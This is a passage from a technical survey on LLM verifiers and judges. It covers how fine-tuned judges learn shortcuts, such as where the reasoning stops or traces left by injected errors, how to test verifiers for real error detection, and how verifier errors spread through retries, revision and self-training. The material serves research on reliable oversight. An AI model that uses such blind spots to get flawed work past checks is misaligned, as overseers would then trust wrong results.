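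Supervised fine-tuning did nothing for Wu and Raghunathan's verifier but worked well for Luo and colleagues' agents. The results may differ because the student can reproduce only some of the teacher's checks. If a teacher runs a program in a terminal and reads an error message, the student can later run the same kind of check and get the same kind of evidence. But if a teacher uses a reference solution to write that the limit is wrong, the student has only the conclusion. This explanation is untested, since the studies also used different models and tasks, and Luo and colleagues did not test on-policy distillation. If it is right, a teacher's written checks will help most when the student can calculate or look up the basis for every claim in them.

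## Testing whether the trained verifier finds real errors

Developers usually test a trained model on examples they kept out of training. This test can fail for a verifier if the way the examples were built accidentally gives away the labels. The verifier can learn to use that clue instead of checking the reasoning. It will then score just as well on new examples that contain the same clue, and fail only on solutions that lack it.

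### The dispute over judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Researchers first debated this question about models that judge chatbot answers. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) fine-tuned open models on 100,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 had scored two answers to the same request. Their largest judge, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of new comparisons. *JudgeLM* compares this figure with 82%, the highest agreement among people on a different test. But the judge was trained to copy GPT-4, so its high agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show that it judges better than a person.

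JudgeLM also reports that the student surpassed its teacher, GPT-4, on two test sets. On comparisons that people had labelled for an earlier judge, PandaLM, the 33-billion-parameter student agreed with the people 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. On JudgeLM's own test, the student gave the same verdict 91.4% of the time when the two answers swapped places, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. The second result measures only consistency, and a judge could be perfectly consistent by calling every pair a tie.

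In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM and three similar judges on one another's tests. One of these judges, Prometheus, had been trained to score single answers, so on tests that compared two answers, they had it score each one separately and took the higher-scoring answer as its choice.

| Test | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-13B | GPT-4 |
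|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's test (pairs) | 82.4% | 66.4% | 77.8% | 54.2% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's test (pairs) | 68.2% | 69.0% | 72.2% | 45.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's test (pairs) | 45.3% | 40.0% | 53.6% | 47.8% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus's test (correlation of scores) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Conversations of several turns | 48.7% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

Each judge came close to GPT-4 or beat it on the judge's own test, but most fell well behind it on other tests. One exception is Auto-J, which did better than PandaLM on PandaLM's test. GPT-4 scored 75.8% on that test, which eliminates the largest JudgeLM's lead over it. That lead may have depended on the version of GPT-4 or the instructions it was given.

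A test called LLMBar gave clearer evidence of a shortcut. In its adversarial parts, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges scored between 17% and 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they tended to choose the better-looking wrong answer. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers tied to one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a language model about a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter judges, to output only a verdict. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, about one point below JudgeLM-7B. Since a far less capable model can nearly match JudgeLM-7B's score, the score is poor evidence of careful judgement, although the larger judge may have worked differently.

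These results are dated, since the judges were based on 2023 models. The judges also mostly assessed the quality of chat answers, where style can reasonably count. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers, although their study wasn't a direct replication. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions by the same model, using three base models and three training methods. On competition mathematics, all nine judges trained on solutions by weaker, older models did worse when they judged solutions by stronger, newer ones.

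Part of that drop came from outdated training data, since judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did better on those solutions in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new solutions to questions they had trained on. Judging a pair with exactly one correct solution is easier than judging a single solution, so a verifier may transfer worse than these judges did.

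### Judges that learned where the reasoning stopped

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) identified one such shortcut. Failure attribution means naming the step, or the agent in a team of agents, that caused a run to fail. It resembles step verification, except that the judge already knows the run failed.

The clearest case comes from the benchmark Who&When Pro, which took runs by several AI agents and injected one error into each by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step. The agent then carried on. One agent, ALFAgent, plays a text game about household tasks. In one run it had to find a cellphone and decided that a CD was an acceptable substitute. In another it declared a book ready to put away although it had never found the book. To catch the second error properly, a judge has to compare the claim with an earlier step, where the agent opened a drawer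 and found it empty.

ALFAgent normally writes out its reasoning at each step, but when a run resumes after the injected error, the remaining steps contain none. The faulty step is therefore the last one with any reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. A program could find the error in those runs by picking the last step with reasoning, without interpreting the text.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models on the benchmark's labels, training each one twice with different random seeds. They split the runs by task so that each model judged only runs of tasks it had not seen in training. They then filled every empty reasoning field after the error with plausible text, which another model wrote from the task and the run, and left the error where it was. People reviewed 72 of the added passages and found a minor wording problem in one.

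| Judge | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

On the original runs, the fine-tuned judges identified the faulty step in 99.7% to 100% of cases, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the added text moved the end of the reasoning, while no untrained judge's accuracy fell by more than 9. All four fine-tuned judges would have scored nearly perfectly on an ordinary test with unseen tasks.

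A control experiment rules out the explanation that extra text merely distracted the judges. Adding a bland sentence to every step after the error lowered the fine-tuned judges' scores by 1 to 59 points. Adding the same sentence to every step before the error, which left the end of the reasoning unchanged, did not lower the scores of the two judges tested.

However, the judges hadn't learned a simple rule to pick the last step with reasoning. After the change, at most 26 of a judge's 310 answers moved to the new last step, and the rest of the lost answers moved to other steps after the true error. The fall in accuracy revealed the problem, which a tester would have missed by checking only whether answers followed the cue to its new place.

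The wording of the runs contained a second cue. Xu and Gao built a classifier that counts words and word pairs in one step at a time, with less weight on common ones. It can't compare steps, yet it found the error in all 311 runs. It also found 95.2% of 3,276 errors in runs from smolagents, another agent in the same benchmark, whose reasoning doesn't stop at the error. The researchers can't tell whether the mistakes are obvious from the text of the faulty steps or whether the injected instruction left traces there.

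With reasoning added after the error, the larger judge, Qwen3-8B, still did 17 to 22 points better with fine-tuning than without it. Some of that gain may be real skill, but the word classifier also kept 91% accuracy on the altered runs, so the judge may have relied on the second cue, wording. The experiment covers one agent, one way of injecting errors, and judges that assessed another model's work. It shows that labels can teach a judge to rely this completely on a shortcut, but not how often that happens when a model is trained to verify its own solutions.

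### Injected and natural errors

A second benchmark in the audit, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. Each method reads a run turn by turn and must name the faulty turn when it first raises an alarm. Xu and Gao compared untrained language models with two classifiers trained on other tasks. One classifier counts words in only the current turn, and the other reads the internal activations of Qwen3-8B as it processes the run so far.

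| Method | 55 natural errors | 108 injected errors | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| Classifier on activations | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |

The word-count classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 errors, but had only 36 in common. They tie only because 66% of the errors in the benchmark are injected. That proportion also puts the classifier on activations in first place, because it leads DeepSeek V4 Pro only when more than 63% of the errors are injected. On natural errors, the only kind found in ordinary use, DeepSeek V4 Pro was ahead by almost 24 points.

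Earlier comparisons suggested that models find injected errors easier to correct than natural ones. Here that holds for the trained classifiers but not for every untrained model. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on the injected errors, a difference that could be due to chance, and the untrained Qwen3-8B did 20 points worse. A test with injected errors can therefore make a verifier look better or worse than it is, and is most likely to make it look better if the verifier was trained on errors injected in the same way.

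Xu and Gao warn that this benchmark partly confounds the source of an error with the kind of task. All the coding errors are injected, and most errors in the agent tasks are natural, so the word-count classifier may simply be better at finding coding errors. Among the 68 errors in agent tasks, its advantage on injected errors shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, and chance could explain what remains. The classifiers' training set also contained about twice as many injected errors as natural ones, which would by itself favour the injected ones.

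The researchers therefore ran another experiment on 468 errors from agent tasks alone. They compared a word classifier with one that saw only a turn's role, position, length and formatting markers. The word classifier found 64.2% of the injected errors, against 44.6% for the other classifier, so injected errors do seem to leave traces in the wording, even within one kind of task. On natural errors, which lack those traces, the word classifier found 58.1% and the other found 63.1%. Natural errors can therefore be located without reading any words, presumably because agents tend to fail at typical points in a run.

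The choice of score can also hide that a strategy is useless. On a third benchmark, Aegis, a judge must name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on an F1 measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But blaming every agent identified exactly the right set in only 1.5% of conversations, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

### What agreement with the teacher leaves out

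*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the solver as a verifier that judges the solver's own proposals. The solver, TMAX-9B, is a terminal agent with 9 billion parameters. At each step it proposes eight commands, the verifier compares them in pairs, and the agent runs the winner. The researchers collected about 117,000 comparisons from a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and fine-tuned the copy to reproduce the stronger model's reasoning, scores and preferences. They did not change the solver's own parameters.

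| Measure | Untrained verifier | Distilled verifier | GPT-5.6 Sol as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference as the teacher on a pair | 59.0% | 74.6% | — |
| Same best command as the teacher | 38.5% | 57.8% | — |
| Tasks solved, TerminalBench-Lite | 54.8% | 57.1% | 68.0% |
| Tasks solved, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.3% | 26.6% | — |

Training removed 38% of the verifier's disagreements with its teacher about pairs of commands on held-out tasks. But it closed only about 18% of the gap in task success between the untrained verifier and GPT-5.6 Sol on TerminalBench-Lite, and it didn't help on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is a little uneven because that model saw all eight commands at once instead of judging pairs.

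Even the distilled verifier's 2.4-point gain over the untrained one on the first benchmark is uncertain. It amounts to 7 more successes in 294 runs, and Kang and colleagues give no interval for the difference. The distilled verifier gained 7.1 points (95% interval 1.4 to 12.9) over using no verifier, which solved 50.0% of tasks.

Agreement can rise this much with so little effect because every pair counts equally. In many pairs, either command would work, but a single bad command can ruin a run. In use, the student's errors also affect which situations come next, and the training data may not cover them. The researchers measured agreement in situations from stored runs, where the student's choices had no such effect. Agreement on the best command fell from 68% in the first four turns of a run to 54% in turns 17 to 32. These figures exclude the 17% of situations in which either version of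 the verifier gave an unusable response.

A more basic limit is that nobody had labelled which commands were right. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with the teacher, not correctness. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, review the disagreements and keep those in which the teacher's preference was clearly justified. It found 3,328 such failures by the untrained verifier and 1,810 by the distilled one, which is some evidence that training made the verifier more accurate. But the review covered only disagreements, so it couldn't find cases where the distilled verifier had copied the teacher's mistakes.

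About two-thirds of the remaining failures concerned what a command would do or whether it could run. In one, an agent had to leave a web server running. One proposed command first killed every process whose command line contained "9090" or "main.go", then started the server. The command's own text contained both strings, so it could kill its own process before starting the server. The distilled verifier identified the matching as broad but still scored this command higher, 7 to 5, because it was meant to start the server properly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored it 2 and the alternative 9. The distilled verifier's comparison followed the teacher's format and included a relevant observation, but it didn't work out what the command would do.

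This verifier also picks the best of eight commands without judging whether any of them is correct. It makes a choice even when all eight are wrong, so its results don't include an error detection rate to compare with those of other verifiers.

### A test protocol

A developer can test whether a verifier finds real errors by taking the following steps in order. Steps 1 and 2 give the detection rate, and the later steps help explain it.

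1. Collect natural errors by the solver itself on unseen problems. Run the solver as users will run it and keep every solution, including those to problems it always fails. Split the data by problem, since the judges that Singh and colleagues trained did better on familiar questions even when the solutions were new. Near-copies of training problems have to go too.

2. Establish the truth independently of the teacher. An answer key or a hidden set of program tests is enough for outcome verdicts, while step verdicts need experts. If the experts can check only some solutions, choose these at random, and don't limit them to cases where the verifier and teacher disagree. Then run the teacher on the same solutions. Errors that the teacher catches and the student misses suggest that training transferred too little, whereas errors that both miss suggest a need for better labels.

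3. Run the same verifier on other models' solutions to the same problems, and run the untrained copy on everything as a baseline. If training raises detection only for other models' errors, the verifier has learned to check but still shares its solver's gaps. A second verifier should judge both sets too, as in the medical-image study, in case the other models' errors are simply more obvious.

4. Move the cues and leave the error in place. First train a simple classifier on the verifier's training labels, showing it only word counts, or only the length of the solution. Xu and Gao call the judge's accuracy on the cases such a classifier gets wrong its "residual accuracy". If the classifier gets almost nothing wrong, this figure means little and the tester has to edit the solutions. In the pencil example, the tester could keep 168 − 95 = 83 and add a confident closing sentence, and the verdict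 should remain "incorrect". Changing only the faulty number and the results that depend on it should turn the verdict to "correct". The untrained copy should judge the same edits, to show how much they disturb a model that never learned the cue.

5. Report results by difficulty and by kind of error. Difficulty can be the solver's success rate over repeated attempts, with a separate group for problems where it keeps giving the same wrong answer. The kinds of error should include any that the teacher judged badly, because students can pick up a judge's blind spots. Each group needs a figure for correct solutions as well, or a verifier that rejects everything hard will look excellent. An overall score should weight the groups by how often users will meet them.

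6. Repeat the test after retraining the solver. A better solver makes different mistakes, and Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older solutions fell behind. Updating the old judge with newer solutions worked about as well as training a new one for two of their three base models. If the developer used the first test to adjust the verifier, the repeat needs new problems.

Steps 4 and 5 draw on the four tests in Xu and Gao's audit, which need no new labels. Most of the work is in the first two steps, and the amount depends mainly on how many wrong solutions the developer needs.

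### How many wrong solutions the test needs

Only wrong solutions make the detection rate more precise. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the true detection rate. The developer doesn't know p beforehand, and the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. With m = 0.05,

n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 385

Estimating the detection rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 wrong solutions. Collecting that many means producing and marking about 3,850 solutions from a solver that is 90% accurate, or 38,500 from one that is 99% accurate. Harder problems would supply errors faster, but the result would then apply to harder problems.

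The verifier doesn't have to judge all 3,850. A random 385 of the correct solutions are enough to estimate, with the same margin, how often it accepts correct work. The developer must then restore the original proportions before calculating pass reliability. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 40% of the wrong ones. In the balanced sample of 770, 69% of the accepted solutions are correct. For the solver's actual output the figure is

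0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 95%

Reporting results for each kind of error requires many more errors. If the 385 wrong solutions divide evenly into five kinds, each kind has 77, which gives a margin of about 11 points. The 55 natural errors in AFTraj give a margin of about 13 points. Comparing two verifiers is also less precise. If a developer tests them on separate samples of 385 wrong solutions, the margin on the difference is about 7 points. Testing both on the same solutions usually gives a smaller margin.

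The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. For example, the 385 wrong solutions might be five attempts at each of 77 problems. If the solver makes the same mistake in all five attempts at a problem, and the verifier judges all five the same way, the 385 solutions provide no more information than 77 would. The developer can avoid this by using one wrong solution per problem. Otherwise, the developer should calculate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole problems, as Xu and Gao did with tasks, rather than single solutions.

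## Using the verdict to select, revise and retrain

When a verifier rejects a solution, the system may discard it and sample another, or ask the solver to revise it. The system may also save accepted solutions to train the next version of the solver. How much the verifier's mistakes matter depends on the use, and a verifier that helps in one can do harm in another.

### Sampling until the verifier accepts

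If a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, because a single false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore levels off at the pass reliability, however many attempts the system makes. False rejections mainly lead to extra attempts, though they also lower pass reliability somewhat.

A model can also check and retry each step of a solution. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025), Yu, Xia and colleagues worked out when this helps. In their setup, the model writes one step, then accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, it tries that step again from the same position, as often as necessary.

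Let μ be the chance that the solver's next step is correct, e₋ the share of correct steps that the verifier rejects, and e₊ the share of wrong steps that it accepts. The theorem is that unlimited retrying gives at least the accuracy of not checking if and only if

e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

The proof is short. On each try, the verifier accepts a correct step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ)e₊. A rejection changes nothing, so

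chance that the accepted step is correct = μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊)

Without checking, a step is correct with probability μ. With checking, the probability that an accepted step is correct is at least μ when 1 − e₋ ≥ μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊, which simplifies to 1 − e₋ ≥ e₊. A solution with n steps is correct only if every step is, so its accuracy is the per-step probability to the power n, and the same condition applies.

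The condition requires the verifier to accept correct steps at least as often as wrong ones, which any verifier better than a coin flip does. Small gains per step compound over a long solution. With μ = 0.8, e₋ = 0.3 and e₊ = 0.2, an accepted step is correct 93% of the time, and the accuracy of a ten-step solution rises from 11% to 50%. The solver needs an average of n / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊) tries, or about 17 here. If the verifier rejected 70% of correct steps, the solver would need about 36 tries, so a system with a strict verifier can run out of attempts in practice.

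The theorem assumes that the rates stay the same on every retry. But a rejection suggests that the step may be hard for the solver or the verifier. Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false rejections is stricter in that case.

They tested the idea on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with only 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The models learned to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles, and a program supplied correct labels for their steps. Retrying improved the two larger models on the harder problems of the kinds used in training, but it did not help the smallest. In multiplication, the smallest model rejected too many correct steps. The best 4-million-parameter Sudoku model did as well as OpenAI's o3-mini.

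Yu and colleagues also let the solver return to an earlier step after several rejections. This helped in Sudoku, where a wrong number leads to visible conflicts, but not in multiplication, where finding an earlier error means redoing the calculation.

Reinforcement learning on final answers then made the verifiers more lenient. In multiplication, false rejections fell but false acceptances rose. The researchers think this happened because training limited the number of attempts, so rejecting correct steps wasted attempts. Accuracy improved on numbers of the lengths used in training but barely on longer ones. A developer who trains a solver and verifier together this way should therefore check both error rates, because accuracy may rise while the verifier detects a smaller share of errors.

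### Picking the highest score

Some systems have the verifier score many candidate solutions and keep the one with the highest score. With more candidates, the verifier's errors can affect the result more often. Suppose that 1% of the solver's attempts are wrong solutions that the verifier scores above every correct one. The system picks such a solution about 10% of the time with 10 candidates and 63% of the time with 100.

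The method in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability that rises with its score, rather than always taking the top-scoring step. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it chooses among them at random, favouring higher scores. It completes several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the final answer. The score combines the chance that the step is correct with the chance that the solution will end correctly, because a step that merely restates the problem is correct but useless. The method had higher average accuracy than the alternatives tested, although the main verifier was a separate model rather than the solver itself.

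### Asking the same verifier again

Another way to reduce false acceptances is to require several acceptances from the same verifier. Let a be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular error on one check. If repeated verdicts on that error are independent, it survives k checks with probability aᵏ. But a differs from one error to another, so over all errors

share that survives k checks = average of aᵏ

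Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of errors with probability a = 0.3 and always accepts the other 10% (a = 1). On a single check it accepts 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 37% of errors. A developer who knew only this average might expect 0.37⁵, or 0.7%, to survive five checks. The true share is

0.9 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1 × 1⁵ ≈ 10.2%

| Checks | Errors that survive | Prediction from the average | Share of survivors that the verifier always accepts |
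|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 37.0% | 27% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 13.7% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 5.1% | 80% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 0.7% | 98% |

The first few checks remove most of the errors that the verifier can catch. After that, more checks accomplish almost nothing.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, develops this into a general theory. If the verifier accepts every correct solution and the solver's accuracy is s, then

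pass reliability after k checks = s / (s + (1 − s) × average of aᵏ)

In the example, a solver that is right half the time can never exceed a pass reliability of 91%, however many checks the system adds. Even if no error always passes, reliability rises slowly with more checks when some errors nearly always pass. In one of Han's examples, the verifier accepts 30% of errors on average, and the acceptance rate varies moderately from error to error. Ten checks bring pass reliability to 98.2%, whereas it would be 99.9994% if the checks were independent.

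Extra checks can lower pass reliability if the verifier also rejects correct solutions. Han gives the example of a verifier that accepts, on average, 67% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, again with a solver that is right half the time. Pass reliability rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. It falls because wrong solutions that almost always pass are more common than correct ones that do, so later checks remove more correct solutions than wrong ones.

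This reversal can matter even when the system can try again. A retry loop returns the first solution that passes, so its chance of being correct is still the pass reliability, which falls when the verifier rejects a larger share of correct solutions. Han's suggestion that the reversal doesn't matter in a retry loop, because false rejections would only add time, is therefore not right in general.

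A developer can detect the problem by collecting only two verdicts on each of the solver's known errors. In the 90/10 example, the verifier would accept an error twice 18.1% of the time, clearly more than the 13.7% expected from independent checks. Measuring the share of errors that always pass takes more verdicts. In Han's simulations, five per error were hardly enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were enough. Han tested these methods only on synthetic data, so the paper doesn't show how much a real verifier's acceptance rate varies from error to error. Iyengar's finding that some wrong answers fool most judges suggests that the variation can be large.

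### Revising after a rejection

False rejections are much more harmful when the solver revises rejected solutions. The solver receives a correct solution labeled wrong and may replace it with an incorrect one, whereas a missed error only leaves a wrong solution unchanged.

Suppose the verifier detects a share d of wrong solutions and rejects a share g of correct ones. Let r be the chance that revision fixes a wrong solution and b the chance that it spoils a correct one. One round of revision changes accuracy by

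(1 − s)dr − sgb

Suppose a verifier detects 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct solutions, and that revision fixes a wrong solution 20% of the time (r = 0.2) and breaks a correct one 50% of the time (b = 0.5). Revising the rejected solutions then raises accuracy by 6.9 percentage points for a solver that is right 30% of the time, but lowers it by 3.3 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Revision breaks even when the solver is right about 71% of the time. The same verifier easily satisfies the condition in the reflection theorem, and would improve both solvers if they discarded rejected solutions and started again. The theorem doesn't cover revision, and Yu and colleagues found no significant gain from teaching their small models to revise.

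This calculation fits the early results on self-correction. GPT-4 lost accuracy on grade-school problems, where it had few errors to fix, and on graph colouring, where it rejected nearly every correct solution. Han cites the decline on reasoning problems as evidence that extra checks by a related model can do harm. But those models were revising their answers, so the result doesn't test the theory of repeated checks.

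A developer can find this kind of damage by counting how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right. Final accuracy isn't enough, because large changes in opposite directions can offset each other. If few answers change from wrong to right, the solver may be unable to use a correct rejection. This happened in the medical-image loop, where better verdicts prevented harm but barely raised accuracy. Better explanations can raise r, as they did in self-trained verification.

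### Training on corrections of rejected answers

The third use of the verdicts is to retrain the solver. A developer can have a teacher correct the rejected solutions and train on the corrections, or train on the solutions that the verifier accepted. If the verifier misses an error, the first method leaves the flawed solution out of the training data, but the second trains the solver to imitate it.

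Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a system in which a cheap solver model answers every question, a verifier model checks the answers, and a teacher model replaces those the verifier rejects. The solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the verifiers were OpenAI models that couldn't see the answer key.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on grade-school problems, false acceptance rose from 12% for the smallest solver to 55% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The rates for the three largest solvers were similar, within the margin of error. The researchers attribute the rise to more capable solvers making more convincing mistakes.

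A better verifier caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the correct ones. On hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter solver's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. The teacher has to replace every rejected answer, so the system lost much of the saving from using a cheap solver.

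Rajput and colleagues then fine-tuned the solver on the teacher's corrections, which made it worse. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, between 14% and 32% of the answers that users would have received were wrong, depending on the training round, compared with about 13% for an untrained copy. The verifier's estimate of this error rate stayed near 3%, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed the problem. Training also harmed the solvers when other models acted as teacher, including a larger Qwen2.5 model. As training continued, some solvers stopped producing answers in a usable format. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap between 3% and the true error rate is too large to attribute to chance.

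### The conjecture that undetected errors persist

Even if training on corrections improved the solver, it might leave most of the undetected errors in place. Suppose a solver gets 40% of problems wrong and the verifier misses a quarter of those errors. The teacher corrects the detected errors, which make up 30% of all answers, but the training data contains no corrections for the other 10%. Rajput and colleagues conjecture that the error rate users experience then falls towards a floor of roughly (1 − s)f, where s is the solver's initial accuracy and f is the verifier's initial false acceptance rate. In this example, the floor is about 10%. It can be lower, because general improvement may fix some of the undetected errors too.

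They never observed this in a real language model, because their training never improved one. Instead they simulated it with a simple classifier that sorted inputs into ten categories. Its verifier accepted any answer in one region of the inputs and was fairly strict elsewhere. The teacher always supplied the right category for rejected answers. After eight rounds, the results were:

| Training data | Wrong answers reaching users |
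|---|---|
| None | 33.4% |
| Corrections of rejected answers | 24.9% |
| The same corrections plus accepted answers | 29.6% |
| Corrections with a perfect verifier | 0.0% |

Adding accepted answers to the training data removed about half the benefit of the corrections, but the result was still better than no training. Some errors are almost certain to persist in the simulation, because the verifier can never reject an error in the chosen region. The simulation is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how large the effect would be in a language model.

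### A model that improved on solutions it had accepted

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, did improve real models by training them only on solutions they had accepted themselves. They used questions without answers, and no stronger teacher or outside tool. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and put each through three kinds of check:

1. It guessed the question from the solution alone and compared the guess with the original.
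2. It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

The model ran each check five times and accepted a solution only if it passed every time. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the first accepted solution to each question. For comparison, they trained another copy on unfiltered solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved on the first attempt.

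| Test | Before training | Trained on unfiltered solutions | Trained on accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

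The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics is the sum of the gains on two tests, and the average is 8.4. Training on unfiltered solutions also raised the mathematics and science scores, so only part of those gains came from the verdicts. In code, training on unfiltered solutions lowered the scores, and filtering turned the loss into a gain. When the check was a single question about correctness, repeated the same number of times, the average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points instead of 8.4.

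Filtering can improve the training data even if the verifier misses many errors. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, so the training data is 80% correct instead of 60%. Training on this data can improve the solver overall, despite the wrong solutions that remain.

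The 12 wrong solutions still in the training data are the ones the verifier can't recognize as wrong. Accuracy may therefore rise while the model keeps making those errors or becomes more confident in them. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, training that included accepted answers also reduced errors overall but left many that the verifier could not detect. Lee and Liang report how many problems the trained model solved, but not what share of the accepted solutions were correct or how many of the remaining errors the model would still accept.

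Rajput and colleagues' failed training of real models doesn't contradict the improvement either. Their solvers learned from another model's answers to problems they had just failed, which probably forced a large change in style, whereas Lee and Liang's models learned from their own writing, mostly on problems they could already solve. Rajput and colleagues trained on accepted answers only in the simulation, so neither paper compares the two methods on the same language model. A direct test would train one copy of a model on corrections and another on accepted solutions, then count how many of each copy's errors the original verifier accepts.

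Training on accepted solutions also saves computation later. Lee and Liang used the same checks to select answers at test time, which took up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model used a single call and did better in five of six comparisons.

### What the theory assumes about the labels

*Verify to Amplify* gives conditions under which a learned verifier can turn a weak solver into a reliable one. The solver needs only some minimum chance of writing a correct next step on most problems. The system samples candidates for each step until the verifier accepts one, and answers "I don't know" if this takes too long. Under the theorem, the chance of a wrong solution after enough training is at most ε, a small number that depends on how many false acceptances the verifier makes while learning and is zero if it makes none.

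The guarantee assumes that labels come from an infallible judge, and that some verifier of the type being trained would agree with that judge on every step. The labels must also cover the situations that the student's own verdicts create. Recordings of a perfect verifier are not enough, because it never rejects a correct step, so the student would not learn what the solver does after such a mistake. The paper proves that a student trained only on such recordings can have a much higher false acceptance rate than one trained interactively on the same amount of data.

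The proof uses the judge's labels as its definition of "correct". If a fallible teacher supplies them by a consistent rule that the student can learn, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the system will rarely output a solution the teacher would reject. Suppose 10% of the solver's proposed steps are correct, 2% are errors that the teacher always accepts, and the teacher rejects the rest. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has ε = 0, but only 10 in 12 of its accepted steps are correct, so a ten-step solution is entirely correct 16% of the time. If the teacher's mistakes follow no consistent rule, no verifier will match all the labels and the theorem doesn't apply.

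### When the model's own verdicts are not enough

The most useful additional check doesn't depend on the solver's knowledge. For code and many calculations, this can be a test that runs the program and compares its output with a known result. The test usually takes little compute to run, but someone has to write it and provide a safe place to run it. A program can also pass every test and still fail on a case the tests leave out. If the solver writes its own tests, they may repeat the mistake in its solution. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied could run any test and still missed many of their own errors.

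A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It makes almost no false acceptances, provided the formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem. A person should confirm that it does, because a mistranslated problem can still have a valid proof. The main difficulty is translating the problem and the argument. If the model can't translate a correct proof, the checker has to reject it or return no verdict. Most questions about history or medical images can't be translated into a formal language.

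A verifier from another model family works in any subject and takes little effort to set up. It needs at least one extra model call per solution, and any correct answer it rejects has to be replaced. It will also make some of the same errors as the solver, and more of them if its own solutions resemble the solver's. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four verifiers with unrelated weaknesses lowered the error rate from 25% to 14%, using four calls per answer, but real models are unlikely to be so independent.

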